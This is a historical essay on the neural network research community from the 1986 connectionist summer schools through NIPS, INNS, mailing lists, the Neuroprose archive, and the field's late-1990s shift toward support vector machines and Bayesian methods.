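The theory behind this rule assumed that every connection has the same strength in both directions, but there is no evidence that the brain is wired like that. Galland and Hinton tried networks in which every connection ran only one way. The rule still worked in practice, as long as there were plenty of indirect paths back.

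The editing probably mattered as much as the contents. Hinton, Sejnowski, Touretzky and Elman divided the 1990 students among themselves, and each student revised a paper in response to detailed comments from one of the four. Grossberg never had anything like this; journals returned his early papers unread. The students also got more criticism than Widrow noticed at Snowbird. The schools served at least three of the five functions of a meeting quite well: training newcomers, judging their work and giving them somewhere to publish it.

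The 1993 volume, edited by Mozer, Smolensky and colleagues, includes a paper by Rich Caruana on multitask learning, which means training one network on several related tasks at once so that what it learns for one helps with the others. Multitask learning became a standard part of machine learning.

### How Yann LeCun got in

LeCun is the best documented of the 1986 students, mostly because he described his experience at length in his interview with Mitchell. He was close to the kind of student the summer school was meant for. His engineering school gave him a fellowship, an office and computers, and his official supervisor had agreed to sign the papers because LeCun looked "smart enough".

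He was less isolated by 1986 than this suggests. Around 1982, after reading the literature of the 1960s, he decided that a network with many layers could learn if some signal travelled backwards through it, and he worked out a way to do this. By 1983 he had found a group of French researchers who studied networks of simple automata. They weren't really connectionists, but they put him in touch with the few people abroad who were, and he learned about Hopfield's work and the Boltzmann machine. Hinton and Sejnowski became the two people he most wanted to meet.

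LeCun met Sejnowski first, at a workshop in France early in 1985, and told him about the algorithm. Sejnowski didn't mention his own work. But according to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, Sejnowski went home and told Hinton about a "kid in France" working on the same things. Later that year, Hinton came to a French conference where LeCun was presenting the work. The paper was in French, but Hinton could follow the mathematics, and he went to find LeCun. LeCun remembers that they could finish each other's sentences. He says he felt then that he had become part of a bigger community, months before the summer school.

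Hinton, who was still on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, invited LeCun to the 1986 school and gave him a slot to talk about his own version of backpropagation. Backpropagation sends each inner unit a gradient, a number for how much the final error would change if that unit's output changed slightly. LeCun's method instead sends the unit a target, the output it should have produced. For example, a unit with an output of 0.3 might receive a target of 1 and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to 1. LeCun had built a network for his doctorate that learned this way, and it more or less worked.

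At the school, McClelland handed out photocopied chapters of the PDP volumes. The Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams version of backpropagation had not yet appeared in print, and everybody was talking about it. LeCun also met Michael Jordan. LeCun's English was terrible at the time, but Jordan could speak French, and they quickly became friends.

After the school, LeCun went back to France to finish his doctorate. A younger student, Léon Bottou, asked to join him because LeCun was the only person in the country working on neural networks. They wrote a program for simulating the networks in about six months. In mid-1987 LeCun became a postdoc with Hinton, who was moving to the University of Toronto that summer. (Hinton's CV lists him at Carnegie Mellon until June.) LeCun spent so long on the program that Hinton thought he wasn't doing anything.

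By early 1988 he was using it to test convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so can recognise a shape wherever it appears. He first tested them on characters he had drawn with a mouse. That June he and Jordan both taught at the second summer school. In October he joined Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, which had a big computer and about 7,000 images of handwritten digits from postcodes. Within two months his network had beaten all earlier results on those images, and by the mid-1990s machines based on this work were reading cheques.

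LeCun already had his algorithm, his interest in vision and his connection to Hinton before he spent ten days or so in Pittsburgh, and without that connection he would probably not have been invited. The school gave him the draft chapters, an audience able to judge his method, and contact with Jordan. The chapters are the most interesting of these. He later switched from targets to gradients, and if the chapters prompted the switch, this is a clear case of a meeting passing on an unpublished result. He doesn't say that they did, however, and the *Nature* paper came out the same year, so reading them that summer may have gained him only a few months.

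The school's part in LeCun's postdoctoral post is harder to judge. Several days together may have helped Hinton decide, but they had got on well from the start and Hinton might easily have made the offer anyway. LeCun doesn't connect his recruitment by Bell Labs with the school. On balance, the school probably sped up his progress and introduced him to more people, but the two meetings in France did more to end his isolation.

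### The people in the photograph

A group photograph is the closest thing to an attendance list for the 1986 school. The Aging & Brain Health Alliance's *Photos* (1995) names 29 people in it. The caption doesn't give the event or the year, but 1986 fits best because the picture includes James Anderson and David Willshaw, established researchers who are not on the faculty list of any later school.

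Eight of the 29 were already senior enough to teach: Anderson, Willshaw, Hinton, Sejnowski, McClelland, Touretzky, Andrew Barto and Dana Ballard. Some of the other 21 may not have been students either. The faculty lists of the later schools and a few other documents give later positions for nine of those 21.

| Person | Later position |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | taught at the 1988 school, then Bell Labs |
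| Michael Jordan | MIT, taught in 1988 and 1990 |
| Richard Durbin | Stanford, taught in 1990 |
| Michael Mozer | University of Colorado, helped to organise the 1993 school |
| Steve Nowlan | Salk Institute, taught in 1993 |
| David Plaut | Carnegie Mellon, taught in 1993 |
| Jordan Pollack | Ohio State University, taught in 1993 |
| Gerald Tesauro | IBM |
| Mark Gluck | director of a health programme at Rutgers University |

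In 1992, Tesauro built a program at IBM that played backgammon at championship level, according to Flagship Pioneering's *a timeline of deep learning*. Gluck directs the Aging & Brain Health Alliance, which posted the photograph online.

The same documents don't cover what the other 12 did later. Some of them are well known (Stanislas Dehaene became one of the best-known neuroscientists in France), but a fair count would need the same search for everyone, including the people nobody has heard of. The caption is also labeled incomplete, so an unknown number of people in the picture are unnamed, probably those who became least famous.

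Nine out of 21 is therefore not a success rate. Seven of the nine were counted because they taught at or helped run a later school, and those teachers were chosen largely by people who had run the earlier schools. A good career also doesn't mean that someone stayed with neural networks. Jordan became very influential in machine learning, but Mitchell recalls that by the early 1990s Jordan had turned to Bayesian networks, a rival approach based on probabilities, so he is a doubtful example of the schools holding connectionists together through the lean years after 1995.

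### Selection or training

Even a complete list of distinguished alumni would not show that the schools made much difference. The organisers looked for students who would do well, and they were good judges. Touretzky and colleagues called the 1990 students "among the best and the brightest in the neural nets game". Such students tend to have good careers whether or not they attend a summer school.

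Peter Dayan came to the 1990 school from Edinburgh, and his paper in the proceedings was about learning from rewards. He later worked in Sejnowski's laboratory, where he and Read Montague realised that certain brain cells that release dopamine might signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The school may have led to this work, because Sejnowski helped to run it and was just then moving to San Diego, but the link is uncertain. In *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a talk on the history of the field, Sejnowski (2018) describes the discovery without mentioning the school. Dayan was also evidently working on rewards before he arrived, since the students had generally sent in their drafts beforehand.

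Randall O'Reilly attended the 1993 school in Boulder, but its effect on him is hard to judge because he had so much other help. His CV, on the CCN Lab's *Curriculum Vitae* page, shows that he was doing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon with McClelland, who taught at the school, and that he also attended a summer institute at Dartmouth College. The school may have helped him, but he was already very well connected for a student.

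A fair test would compare the last students admitted with the applicants who only just missed a place, because those applicants would have been nearly as promising. If 16 of the last 20 students admitted in 1988 had still been working on neural networks in 2000, compared with 12 of the 20 applicants who came closest to getting in, the school might have kept four people in the field. But even if the school had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. With the same proportions across three schools, 48 out of 60 compared with 36 out of 60, the probability would fall to about one in 50.

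The comparison would still probably understate what a school can do in a field with no other meetings, because by 1988 a rejected student could go to one of several conferences instead. Students did not have that option for most of the 1970s. The comparison would also have to count everyone still active in 2000, well known or not, since the question is whether people stayed in the field.

No such comparison appears to exist, though the material for one once did. Every applicant in 1988 had to post a CV and a piece of research to Touretzky's department in Pittsburgh by 1 March, and he promised to tell them the result by mid-April, so someone there must have had the names of the students who were rejected.

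## Open conferences, journals and mailing lists from 1987 to the mid-1990s

A student whom Touretzky turned away in 1988 could instead go to either of two conferences that had started the year before. Almost 2,000 people attended the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego in June 1987, and several hundred attended the first NIPS in Denver that November. Both were open conferences, meaning that anyone could attend and submit work for review. The San Diego organisers wanted to reach as many people as they could, while those in Denver wanted strong papers and an audience that mixed engineers and physicists with biologists.

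Between conferences, connectionists kept in touch through e-mail lists, a free archive of unpublished papers and two new journals. The lists and the archive cost very little to run, so they may be the most useful models for a field about to lose its funding. But the lists, archive and journals all started during the boom, so their early growth isn't evidence of how well they would work in a decline.

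### San Diego and the International Neural Network Society

Bart Kosko and Robert Hecht-Nielsen started planning the San Diego conference with the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, and asked Grossberg to be general chairman. Grossberg recalls in *Towards building a neural networks community* that the conference had almost no budget for putting the programme together, and that several people at the IEEE doubted it would happen. On Christmas Eve 1986, he and Carpenter took thousands of brochures to their local post office near Boston. The staff refused to put the stamps on, so the two spent the afternoon licking them.

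The conference ran from 21 to 24 June 1987, with hundreds of papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), which Widrow directed, also puts the attendance at about 2,000, roughly twelve times that of Snowbird 14 months earlier.

The San Diego audience may also have outnumbered the field's researchers in the United States. In February 1988 Widrow estimated that hundreds of people were working on neural networks in the country, with about as many in Europe and many hundreds more in Japan and elsewhere. Many in the audience were presumably engineers, managers and investors who had heard that something exciting was going on. Widrow wrote with concern that the field's solid results had come with publicity, venture capital and exaggeration, and that the "hype" made the work controversial among scientists.

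Grossberg used his plenary lecture to announce the International Neural Network Society (INNS). He felt the field needed a society whose members elected its leaders, and he invited researchers "of multiple persuasions" onto the first board. INNS's *Society History* describes the aim as open discussion across disciplines. In the 14 months of his presidency, 3,071 people joined from 38 countries and 49 American states. By his count, 27 percent were engineers, 20 percent life scientists and 19 percent computer and information scientists, with 2 percent in business and 7 percent in other fields. These figures add up to 75 percent, so he probably left out a category.

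Three thousand members is impressive for a field that had about 200 researchers in 1986, but they joined while the subject was fashionable and may not have stayed. Most of the rural sociologists Crane studied published a paper or two and left. The number of INNS members still paying dues in 2000 would be much better evidence of whether the society kept people in the field.

The society held its own first meeting in Boston in September 1988, with 14 other societies cooperating. In 1989 INNS and the IEEE merged their conferences into the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). An announcement in Neuron Digest (1990) described the 1991 meeting in Seattle as the neural network industry's largest trade show. Early registration cost $50 for students, $195 for members of either body and $295 for everyone else, and prices at the door were up to $200 higher. The merger doesn't seem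 to have been complete or permanent, because the IEEE held its own International Conference on Neural Networks in Perth, Australia, in November 1995.

The size of the San Diego conference did help bring about the study that Widrow directed. Jasper Lupo commissioned it for DARPA, the research agency that had chosen symbolic AI over Rosenblatt in the 1960s, and in the foreword he gave the turnout of almost 2,000 as the first of his reasons. DARPA's call for position papers then drew nearly 300 responses, and the study's panels heard about 250 presentations in five months.

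Grossberg gives the credit to lectures he began at Lincoln Laboratory in 1985. The two explanations are compatible, since Lupo says Al Gschwendtner of Lincoln Laboratory suggested the study. A large crowd can get a funder's attention, but a field can't draw one during a slump, when it most needs that attention.

### How the first NIPS worked

Fesenmaier puts attendance at NIPS in Denver at about 600, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts it at about 750. The higher figure is probably closer, because Widrow recorded it within four months of the conference, and Edward Posner and Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who ran the conference, served on the Lincoln Laboratory study's panels. On either figure, NIPS was roughly a third the size of the San Diego conference.

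Posner, a Caltech professor and the chief technologist of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was the general chairman. He had good contacts in the IEEE's Information Theory Group, which agreed to sponsor the conference. Writing for Caltech, Abu-Mostafa says the sponsorship is why the name has "Information Processing" in it rather than "Computation". The organisers nearly changed the name when they noticed that its acronym had once been an ethnic slur, but they decided that nobody used the word that way any more. In 1987 the title also ended with "Natural and Synthetic", which suited a conference for people who studied brains and people who built machines.

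The organisers appointed two liaisons to attract both groups. Bower publicised the conference in the Society for Neuroscience, and Jackel in the American Physical Society. Anderson had said of the 1979 workshop that people were doing the same thing without knowing it, and the liaisons were an easy way to reach such people through societies they already belonged to. For the same reason, Abu-Mostafa chose as the first two speakers Carver Mead of Caltech, who spoke about the engineering side, and Sejnowski, who spoke about the biological side.

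The plan seems to have worked. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* lists 90 papers from the first conference. Judging by their titles, about a fifth are about real brains or nerve cells, including one on how catfish track their prey. Among the others, Hinton and McClelland proposed a new learning method, Smolensky wrote about how networks could represent structure, and Tesauro and Sejnowski described a network that learned to play backgammon. Grossberg reported that life scientists also made up a fifth of INNS, so the two camps were more alike in this respect than their leaders might have thought.

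Keeping biologists at NIPS proved harder than attracting them. Bower had brought neuroscientists to the conference in 1987, but within about five years he was helping to run a separate meeting for them. In July 1993, Neuron Digest announced that he was offering travel grants for the second annual Computation and Neural Systems Meeting.

Abu-Mostafa also insisted that posters have the same standing as talks. At many conferences, posters are for work that wasn't good enough for a talk, so good researchers avoid them. He presented his only paper at the conference, on how entropy relates to the number of connections in a network, as a poster. He says this convinced people that the organisers were serious.

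Good posters let the organisers accept more work and still put everyone in the same room for the talks. If all 90 authors had given 20-minute talks, the talks would have taken 30 hours. The organisers would have had to cut most of the papers or run parallel sessions, and the physicists could then have spent the whole conference listening to other physicists. The practice seems to have lasted, since Neuron Digest for 8 November 1990 has a notice from that year's programme chairman, John Moody of Yale, about video equipment for "poster spotlight" presenters, who appeared in the main hall along with the speakers.

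Abu-Mostafa was, by his own account, strict in selecting papers. He told Fesenmaier that he "sweated bullets" over the programme because he thought the conference's success depended on the quality of the papers. When he wanted to reject one by a fellow organiser, Posner told him that "you can't go through life like this" and overruled him, for the only time that year.

It is hard to judge how strict the selection was in practice without knowing how many people submitted papers. Widrow's overview for the DARPA study offers some outside support. It describes the Denver conference as "an excellent scientific meeting", but gives only the dates, number of papers and attendance for San Diego. NIPS reviewers could reject the sort of weak paper he had heard at Snowbird, and anyone could attend, whereas Snowbird's organisers had selected the participants rather than the papers.

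After the main conference, participants went on to workshops at a ski resort, which Wikipedia's article on the conference says continued until 2013. The workshops kept some of Snowbird's informality within a larger and more open event. They had their own call for proposals, which Neuron Digest carried in February 1990 next to the call for papers, so anyone who read that open mailing list could suggest a topic, even one too new or unfinished for the main programme. Staying for the workshops meant extra nights at a resort, which a Bell Labs researcher could afford more easily than a student paying his own way.

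### Posner's foundation

The founders handed the conference to others almost immediately. Posner and Abu-Mostafa asked Sejnowski to organise the second one, and by 1990 Moody ran the programme. Posner also set up a foundation, which still runs the conference. A foundation can keep a surplus and sign a hotel contract two years ahead, which a committee formed for a single event can't easily do. It can also appoint next year's chairmen without waiting for a sponsor to agree.

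Posner, the founder, died in 1993, so the foundation was in place before the second lean period began. Sejnowski became the foundation's president. The 2024 conference was the 38th, so there has been one every year since 1987, including throughout that lean period.

Many of the same people, including Sejnowski and Hinton, ran the summer schools, but the organisers put together a new set of sponsors each time, and the last school was in 1993. The conferences probably lasted longer both because they had a standing organisation and because hundreds of people paid to attend, whereas the summer schools charged no tuition. A foundation would have had trouble keeping the schools going without a regular income.

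### The rivalry between the two camps

Bower is the only first-hand witness who explicitly describes a rivalry between NIPS and INNS. He calls it an interesting conflict, already full of claims about who had thought of what first. He says he could tell the story but does not. He also says he had "no horse in the race", which slightly overstates his neutrality, since he was one of NIPS's two liaisons and had three papers in its first proceedings.

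Grossberg's editorial shows the rivalry mostly by omission. It covers the meetings at Scottsdale and San Diego, the founding of INNS, the journal and the joint conference with the IEEE, but never mentions NIPS. It describes other conferences as something his own efforts "helped to trigger". He mentions Hopfield to say that what people call the Hopfield model is the Additive Model he had introduced in 1957–58. The Caltech circle had started with a workshop on that model, so Grossberg was claiming credit for the idea that had brought NIPS's founders together. Near the end he recommends summer schools where modellers would judge one another's work "independent of their clique affiliations", so he evidently thought the cliques still existed in 2010.

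Neither Grossberg nor Carpenter has a paper in the first NIPS proceedings, but that doesn't necessarily mean they boycotted it, since they had just run a conference of their own. The two groups worked together when they had a reason to. Grossberg, Carpenter, Kosko and Hecht-Nielsen all took part in the DARPA study alongside Posner, Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis, and the study was under way in the month of the first NIPS. The division was even weaker among less prominent researchers. Robert Marks of the University of Washington co-wrote two papers at the first NIPS, and in 1995 he was sending out press releases for the IEEE's neural network council.

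The quarrel therefore seems to have been between a few leaders, mainly over credit. It left the field with two conferences and two journals, which it could sustain in 1988, when they were growing. A field of 200 people would have found that much harder. Most of those who later led the revival came from the NIPS side, but this was because of what happened in the 2000s, not the outcome of the 1987 quarrel.

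### The Connectionists mailing list

Conferences took place once or twice a year. Between them, researchers kept in touch by e-mail, and the main channels served different purposes.

| | Who ran it | Who could use it | Cost to the reader | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectionists | Touretzky, Carnegie Mellon | researchers and students in the field | free | unknown |
| Neuron Digest | Peter Marvit, Hewlett-Packard, later the University of Pennsylvania | anyone | free | 2,400 subscribers, perhaps 40,000 readers |
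| Neuroprose | Jordan Pollack, Ohio State University | anyone with a suitable connection | free | unknown |
| *Neural Networks* | Grossberg, for INNS | anyone | a subscription | the society had 3,071 members in 1988 |
| *Neural Computation* | Sejnowski, for MIT Press | anyone | a subscription | unknown |

The mailing lists were free only to people with a network connection, and around 1990 few people had one except through a university, a large company or a government laboratory. A researcher who lost their job could easily lose access to the lists as well.

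Connectionists was the more exclusive of the two lists. It admitted only students and faculty actively doing connectionist research, according to Dubey, Crabbe and Kantrowitz (2003) in *Artificial Intelligence FAQ*, a guide to the subject's online resources. Somebody also checked each message before it went out, as the routing information on old messages shows. Kappen's (1995) job advertisement, *University of Nijmegen, Postdoctoral Fellowship*, reached Carnegie Mellon at 11:24 a.m. on 31 October, and two more messages arrived before 1 p.m. All three went out within four minutes of each other, shortly after 1:30 p.m., from a machine whose name began with Touretzky's initials. Two days later, one batch went out after lunch and another at about 8 p.m., so someone was evidently going through the queue once or twice a day.

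The list's rules survive because DeLiang Wang, a researcher at Ohio State, was annoyed with a different list. In 2001 he told the members of a list on hearing research that he deleted many of their messages before reaching the end of the first paragraph. Wang (2001), in *Improving SNR on the list*, held up Connectionists as a better model and copied out its regular reminder to members. ("SNR" is signal-to-noise ratio, here the share of messages worth reading.) The main rules were roughly these:

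- Authors could announce a new paper if readers could get hold of it, either online or by writing to the author.
- Organisers could announce a conference twice, with an extra reminder for major ones such as NIPS, IJCNN and INNS.
- Job adverts had to mention neural networks or something closely related.
- Anyone asking for references had to do the library work first, and post the resulting bibliography along with the question.

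The last rule required people who got help to give everyone else something useful in return. The conference rule gave NIPS, IJCNN and INNS the same privilege, so the list treated the rival camps as one community.

In 1995 people used the list to share teaching material and advertise jobs. In April Arun Jagota, who was teaching from a standard textbook that had no exercises, offered members the set he had written (Jagota, 1995, *HKP excercises*). In October the Jet Propulsion Laboratory advertised for people to design neural network chips (JPL, 1995), and in early November the University of Sydney advertised a three-year research fellowship. Few departments would have had a colleague who could pass on all of this, and the job adverts especially must have helped some people to stay in the field. We can't tell how many from the archive, because it records only the messages people sent, not what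 readers did in response.

Wang's message is also slight evidence that the list survived well into the second lean period, since the list he described in 2001 still had a moderator and was still worth reading. The 2003 guide lists it too, but that is weaker evidence because the guide also includes lists that its editors suspected were dead.

### One issue of Neuron Digest

Neuron Digest was open to everyone. Marvit sent out collected messages four to eight times a month, and each digest also went to a group on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that predated the Web. CCL's *Neuron*, an entry in an online directory, lists 2,400 direct subscribers and says that as many as 40,000 people might read the digest, because many sites passed it on. The readership figure is a guess, but the count of direct subscribers alone is not far short of the membership of INNS.

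The issue of 13 December 1990 has 11 items. Eight offer papers or technical reports, two are about the Seattle conference, and one advertises Grossberg and Carpenter's graduate programme at Boston University, which taught its courses in the evenings so that people with jobs could attend. The second Seattle notice was included because a reader had pointed out that the first left out the conference date.

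"Learning a synaptic learning rule", by the brothers Yoshua and Samy Bengio in Montreal, was one of eight reports offered in 1990 to anybody on the mailing list. Normally a researcher decides on the rule by which a network changes its weights. The Bengios proposed to write the rule as a formula with adjustable numbers and have a computer search for the values that made networks learn well. In a very simple version, the change in a weight might be *a* times the activity of the sending unit times the activity of the receiving unit, minus *b* times the present weight, and the computer would search for *a* and *b*. To avoid finding a rule that suited only one problem, they would use the same formula for many connections, in several networks learning different tasks. Yoshua Bengio later became one of the best-known people in the field.

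Another item in the connectionist newsletter came from opponents and included instructions for getting their full report. In it, Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues at MIT challenged connectionists' favourite example, children's learning of the past tense. They had gone through 11,500 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 69 children and found that mistakes such as "comed" made up only 2.5 percent of a typical child's forms. Rumelhart and McClelland had explained these mistakes in *Parallel Distributed Processing* by a rise in the number or proportion of regular verbs that children meet, but the MIT group found no support for that.

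Beginners could use the digest as well. In the issue of 8 November 1990, Ade Miller, a student who had just started a doctorate on neural networks for medical images and astronomy, asked for useful references on running the networks on parallel computers. He had looked at the PDP volumes so far. His question would probably have broken the rule on Connectionists about doing the library work first. The same issue has an English list of all 76 presentations from the first annual conference of the Japanese Neural Network Society. Hideki Kawahara compiled it from translations made mostly by the speakers.

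The digest could take weeks to distribute a message. The Bengios' message is dated 21 November and went out 22 days later. The digest also depended heavily on one volunteer, Marvit, and moved with him from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories to the University of Pennsylvania.

### Neuroprose

Subscribers could get the Bengios' report by ftp, an early method of copying files from a distant computer. The message listed the steps for connecting to a machine at Ohio State, logging in as "anonymous" with the password "neuron", opening the neuroprose directory, and copying, decompressing and printing the file. The Bengios also offered to mail paper copies, but asked people to request one only if they couldn't use ftp.

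This archive belonged to Jordan Pollack, who had been at the 1986 summer school and was by then on the faculty at Ohio State. Authors put their files there and announced them on the mailing lists. The archive was working by November 1990, most of a year before physicists got the preprint server that became arXiv. Without it, getting a report could be slow and cost money. In the same issue of Neuron Digest, a student at the University of Texas offered his thesis as a technical report, for which readers had to post a bank cheque for $5.

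A student with no contacts could get unpublished papers from Neuroprose, whereas a scientist in one of Price's invisible colleges had to know the right people to receive them. Passing on unpublished results is the only one of a meeting's five possible functions that a free archive performs better than any workshop, at least once somebody has written the results up.

Some authors still wanted to limit how far the news spread. Pan (1995), in *Linsker's Network*, announced a report available from the Ohio State archive and asked members of Connectionists, in capitals, not to forward the message to other boards. By that autumn the archive was also becoming less necessary. In November 1995 Rainer Malaka of Karlsruhe told the list that his papers were on his group's own Web page. Researchers could now put their own papers online, a job Pollack had done for the whole field, but readers then had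 to know where to look.

### The two journals

People needed peer-reviewed papers to get jobs, and preprints didn't help much. Grossberg founded *Neural Networks* to give the field somewhere to publish. He dates the first issue to 1987, but Widrow wrote in February 1988 that volume 1, number 1 had just appeared, dated 1988. Volume 23 came out in 2010, which supports Widrow's date.

Sejnowski edited the second journal, *Neural Computation*, which MIT Press began publishing in 1989. Its first volume included the paper in which LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs described their network for reading handwritten postcodes. Each camp now had a journal as well as a conference. An author who had fallen out with one editor could try the other, which was a greater advantage than any that came from having two conferences.

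Crane had warned that a group with its own journal can use it to escape outside criticism. Grossberg founded *Neural Networks*, was the first president of the society behind it and served as its editor-in-chief for more than 20 years, so one person had a lot of influence over the journal. But the European and Japanese societies came to share it and had their own editorial offices. General journals also began to accept more modelling work. Grossberg says that he and other modellers went on to publish many articles in *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review*, which had once sent his papers back.

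Journals were too slow to be a source of news. In the December 1990 issue of Neuron Digest, Martin Møller of the University of Aarhus in Denmark announced a method for training networks that he said was at least ten times as fast as standard backpropagation. Anyone with ftp could print the paper from the Neuroprose archive that day. The journal *Neural Networks* published it in 1993.

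## How NIPS turned away from neural networks, 1995 to 2003

In 1990, 38 of the 143 papers at NIPS had "neural network" or "neural net" in the title, going by the list in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1990*. In 2000, 2 of 152 did. By then most people at the conference preferred other machine learning methods, chiefly support vector machines and Bayesian methods. These methods had real advantages at the time. Fashion and prejudice also played some part in the change, and connectionists tend to remember them as the reason for it.

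### Support vector machines

The first papers on support vector machines came from LeCun's own group at Bell Labs, where Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes, Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser were his colleagues. The method sorts cases into two classes by putting the boundary between them as far as possible from the nearest case in each.

Suppose a blood test gives readings of 1 and 2 for two healthy patients and 6 and 7 for two sick ones. Any cut-off between 2 and 6 classifies all four correctly, and a perceptron would stop at the first one it reached. A support vector machine gives each reading *x* a score, *wx* + *b*, which must be at least +1 for the sick and at most −1 for the healthy, and uses the smallest *w* that allows this. In this case *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −2, so the reading of 2 scores −1, the reading of 6 scores +1, and the boundary, where the score is zero, is at 4. Only the readings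 of 2 and 6, the "support vectors", determine the boundary, so it wouldn't move if the other sick patient had a reading of 70.

The method can also solve problems that a single perceptron can't, such as "exclusive or". With the product of the two inputs as a third input, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two outcomes. A kernel is a formula that compares two cases as if they included a great many such products as extra inputs, without calculating each one.

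Researchers liked three things about this. The first was that searching for the smallest *w* is like finding the bottom of a bowl, so everybody who runs the search on the same data with the same settings gets the same answer. Training a many-layered network is more like looking for the lowest point in a mountain range. Jordan Pollack, who ran the Neuroprose archive, and John Kolen had a paper at NIPS in 1990 called "Back Propagation Is Sensitive to Initial Conditions". "Exponentially Many Local Minima for Single Neurons" followed at NIPS in 1995 (ML Anthology, *NeurIPS 1995*). A local minimum is a dip where training can get stuck even though there are deeper ones elsewhere.

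Support vector machines also came with guarantees about error. Suppose a machine trains on 1,000 cases and ends up with 50 support vectors. Removing one of the other 950 cases and retraining leaves the boundary where it was, so the machine still classifies the removed case correctly. Leaving out each case in turn therefore produces at most 50 errors in 1,000 tests, which suggests an error rate of no more than about 5 percent on new cases from the same source. (The exact theorem is about averages over many training sets.) The comparable guarantees for large networks were usually too loose to be useful.

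The machines did well on small datasets, too. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, LeCun says that computer vision datasets had only a few thousand examples, and that a convolutional network of the time would learn them perfectly but do much worse than ordinary vision systems on new images. Hinton says in the same history that the other methods were easier for a novice to use and did as well or better on many problems.

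LeCun was less generous when he talked to Mitchell. He said neural networks "really worked very well", but people dropped them for methods with easier theory, until networks became a "topic of mockery". Both statements can be true, because handwritten digit recognition was one of the few problems with plenty of examples. LeCun also had a good scientific objection to kernel methods, which was that the user chooses in advance how to compare cases, whereas a many-layered network can learn which features of an image matter. But in 1998 there was little evidence that this would be decisive for harder problems.

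### Bayesian methods

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A Bayesian keeps many sets, gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was before the data were seen, and averages their predictions. Suppose one set has a probability of 0.6 and predicts a 90 percent chance that a patient is ill, and another has a probability of 0.4 and predicts 20 percent. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 percent. Somebody who kept only the more probable set would predict 90 percent, which is far too confident if the data are scarce.

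Other Bayesians worked with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use probabilities to show how things such as diseases and symptoms depend on each other. Mitchell recalls that speakers took care to call their Bayesian methods "principled", and everyone understood this to imply that neural network research was not.

A good part of the competition that neural networks faced came from within the connectionist community. "Gaussian Processes for Regression", one of the influential Bayesian papers at NIPS in 1995, was by Christopher Williams and Carl Rasmussen, and Rasmussen was Hinton's doctoral student. Support vector machines also came out of a connectionist group, LeCun's.

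Statisticians' instinctive response to neural networks was that they were just another nonlinear model, according to a textbook quoted in John D. Cook's *the big deal about neural networks* (2016). The textbook also says that computer scientists solved problems on a scale statisticians weren't used to, and that inventions of the mid-1990s then left neural networks "passé".

### Counting titles

The NIPS proceedings allow a rough check on how fast this happened. The figures for the last year come from ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000*.

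| Words in the title | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural network(s) or neural net(s) | 38 | 23 | 2 |
| connectionist or connectionism | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Bayes or Bayesian | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| support vector, SVM or kernel | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All papers | 143 | 152 | 152 |

The share of NIPS paper titles containing "neural network" had fallen from 27 to 15 percent before any title mentioned support vectors, so the new method can't explain that part of the decline. Perhaps authors no longer saw a need to say "neural network" at a neural network conference, or perhaps interest in the subject was already falling.

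Three studies that used computers to sort NIPS papers broadly agree with the table. *Timeline* (2012) traces the kernel topic to three papers in 1996. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) shows support vector machines peaking in the late 1990s, Bayesian inference rising steadily and neural network architecture declining.

The third, *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025), used a language model to answer 20 questions about each paper. By this measure, neural networks were out of favour from about 1999 to 2013, and the Bayesian approach dominated only from about 2006 to 2015. The dates are tentative because the researchers chose the subject already expecting such a pattern. Still, the dates suggest that kernel methods did more than Bayesian methods to displace neural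 networks in the 1990s.

But titles exaggerate the change. Hinton had three papers at NIPS in 2000 and Yoshua Bengio had two, including "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", which used a network to predict the next word in a text. None of the five titles includes "neural network". If the authors were avoiding the phrase, that is some evidence of stigma, but it also means work on networks survived at NIPS under other names, much as Widrow's rule had survived in adaptive filters.

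### Rejected papers and reluctant students

Counts of accepted papers can't show whether reviewers were unfair, because they would also fall if people stopped submitting. The best evidence about submissions comes from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), who recalled in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that the NIPS organisers had pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, but Platt had invented a popular way to train support vector machines, so the remark was not just a complaint from neural network researchers.

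The remark includes no figures, and a correlation doesn't prove prejudice. Many neural network papers in those years tested a new algorithm on toy problems or didn't compare it with other methods, and reviewers were right to reject them. The strongest researchers may also have moved to the newer subjects first.

In the interview that Deep Dojo quotes, Bengio recalls prejudice against neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He says he had to press his students to work on them because they were afraid their papers would be rejected. Some were rejected for what he considers the wrong reasons, such as "We don't do neural nets anymore." LeCun told Mitchell that papers on neural networks were "mostly rejected" until about 2007.

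But NIPS rejected most papers on every subject. It accepted 207 of 710 submissions in 2002 and 198 of 717 in 2003, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*. At the 2002 rate of 29 percent, a student who submitted one paper a year for three years would have more than a one in three chance of getting nothing in, even if reviewers had no bias. If reviewers accepted neural network papers at half that rate, the chance would rise to about three in five. Anyone in a single laboratory would find it hard to tell these situations apart. Bengio's memory of what reviewers wrote is therefore better evidence of bias than the number of rejections. Together with the organisers' remark, it makes some bias likely, though the extent is unknown.

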